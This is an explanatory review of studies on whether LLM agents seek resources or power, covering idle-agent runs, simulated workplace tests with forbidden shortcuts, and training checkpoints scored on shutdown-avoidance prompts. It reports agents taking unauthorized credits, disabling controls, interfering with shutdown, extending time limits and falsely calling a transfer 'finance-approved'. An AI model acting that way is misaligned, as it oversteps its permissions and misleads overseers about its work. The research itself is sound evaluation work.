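If agents had a lasting aim to gain resources, it might be easier to see when they had no assigned work. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each and told them they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became the starting point for the next. The agents could store notes in memory and message a human operator.

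Some agents started projects, some ran experiments on their own behavior, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature. None asked for more capabilities or tried to persist beyond its session. One agent, running on o3, designed a search algorithm modeled on ant colonies and wrote a program to simulate it. It had no way to run the program, so it worked through the code in text and found four bugs. Extra compute would have been useful, but the agent didn't ask for any.

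The agents had few ways to show a lasting aim in this setting. They had no tool for reaching other machines, and the software restarted them automatically with their memories intact, so they had nothing to protect for ten cycles. Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out uncommon behavior. If each run independently had a 15% chance of including a request for more capabilities, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 18 included one.

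### Tests that put extra compute within reach

A better test gives agents a task, a limit and a forbidden way around the limit. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven such tasks in simulated workplaces, where agents work with files, tools and policy documents. Several involve computing resources:

- An agent has to submit a training job before a deadline. It can request more quota, or submit the job under an account with higher limits that nobody assigned to it.
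- An agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.
- An agent has to save a training run that cost controls are about to end. It can export the model's weights and ask for more time, or disable the controls.
- An agent has to finish its analyses before a virtual machine shuts down. It can submit them through the official tool, or interfere with the shutdown.

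The other three tasks involve a restricted financial reserve, maintenance controls and hidden notes for later sessions. The agent has to find the shortcut without any mention of it in the prompt. Software then checks the files and services to see whether the agent used the shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning.

The researchers ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, for 1,680 samples in all. Agents took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The cloud-credit, maintenance and virtual-machine tasks produced 73 cases. The other four tasks, including the one with the training quota, produced 13 in 960 samples.

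The conditions help distinguish between the three explanations. The table gives the number of shortcuts in six of the conditions. Some of these numbers are derived from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 samples |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but the prompt presents success as critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
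| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. Even then, agents avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of the samples. The total of 86 includes 18 cases in which the policy allowed what the agents did, so it overstates how often they broke rules.

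The last row is evidence against a lasting aim to gain resources. A system with that aim would have reason to take resources whenever it had permission, even if the task didn't need them. Agents did so only once in 210 samples. But a model with such an aim might see no point in collecting credits in a short simulated job, or might hold back because it suspected a test. The researchers found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 transcripts, but they can't rule out unexpressed suspicion.

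The transcripts are consistent with agents trying to complete the task as literally stated. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to complete the task in 83. In 78 of those, the agent's text connected the shortcut to the task, and in 74 the agent had tried the official route first. On the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 cut its own services, was still short, and took 500 credits from another team. It wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route, but reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

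In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent had opened the policy or another document that stated the boundary before it took the shortcut, so it hadn't simply overlooked the rules. Some final reports were also false, as when Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". An agent that seeks reward might misreport to get credit for a finished job, although the researchers caution that such false reports don't establish deliberate deception. The test wasn't designed to detect whether a model has a learned idea of reward, so it can't distinguish reward-seeking from taking the job too literally.

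In a small follow-up on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples when the official route was blocked. The researchers then separately tried a reminder of the policy, a statement of the boundary in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the route was blocked. Each change reduced the count to 4 of 18. An agent determined to get resources would have had little reason to respond to the reporting option, but one trying to finish a job could treat a report as an acceptable ending.

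### Answers before and after verifiable rewards

The workplace tests can't show what verifiable rewards contributed, because they compare finished models whose developers used many kinds of training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its developers first trained it to imitate examples, then to produce answers that matched recorded preferences, and finally trained it with verifiable rewards. They also released versions saved during training.

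The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 prompts. The prompts cover six topics, such as avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems and running copies of itself, but none is specifically about getting compute. Another language model judged whether each response expressed the behavior being tested. The share that did was 25.0% after imitation, 38.2% after preference training, 46.1% at step 200 of training with verifiable rewards and 11.8% at the end.

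The early rise is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. More than half of the rise came before training with verifiable rewards began. Apart from step 200, every version from preference training through step 450 scored between 34% and 41%, so the peak at that step may be due to chance. A second judge also disagreed with the first on 45% of the responses at step 200.

The later fall is steadier. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after imitation. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. Their result counts against the idea that more training of this kind steadily makes a model more likely to express such aims.

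However, the researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more responses would have been cut off before it reached a decision, and that alone could have lowered the scores. The prompts also asked only for text, and a model that writes less about copying itself may still extend a time limit when a job runs over. The AI Scientist extended its time limit in this way, though it was not shown to have any aim beyond its experiment.
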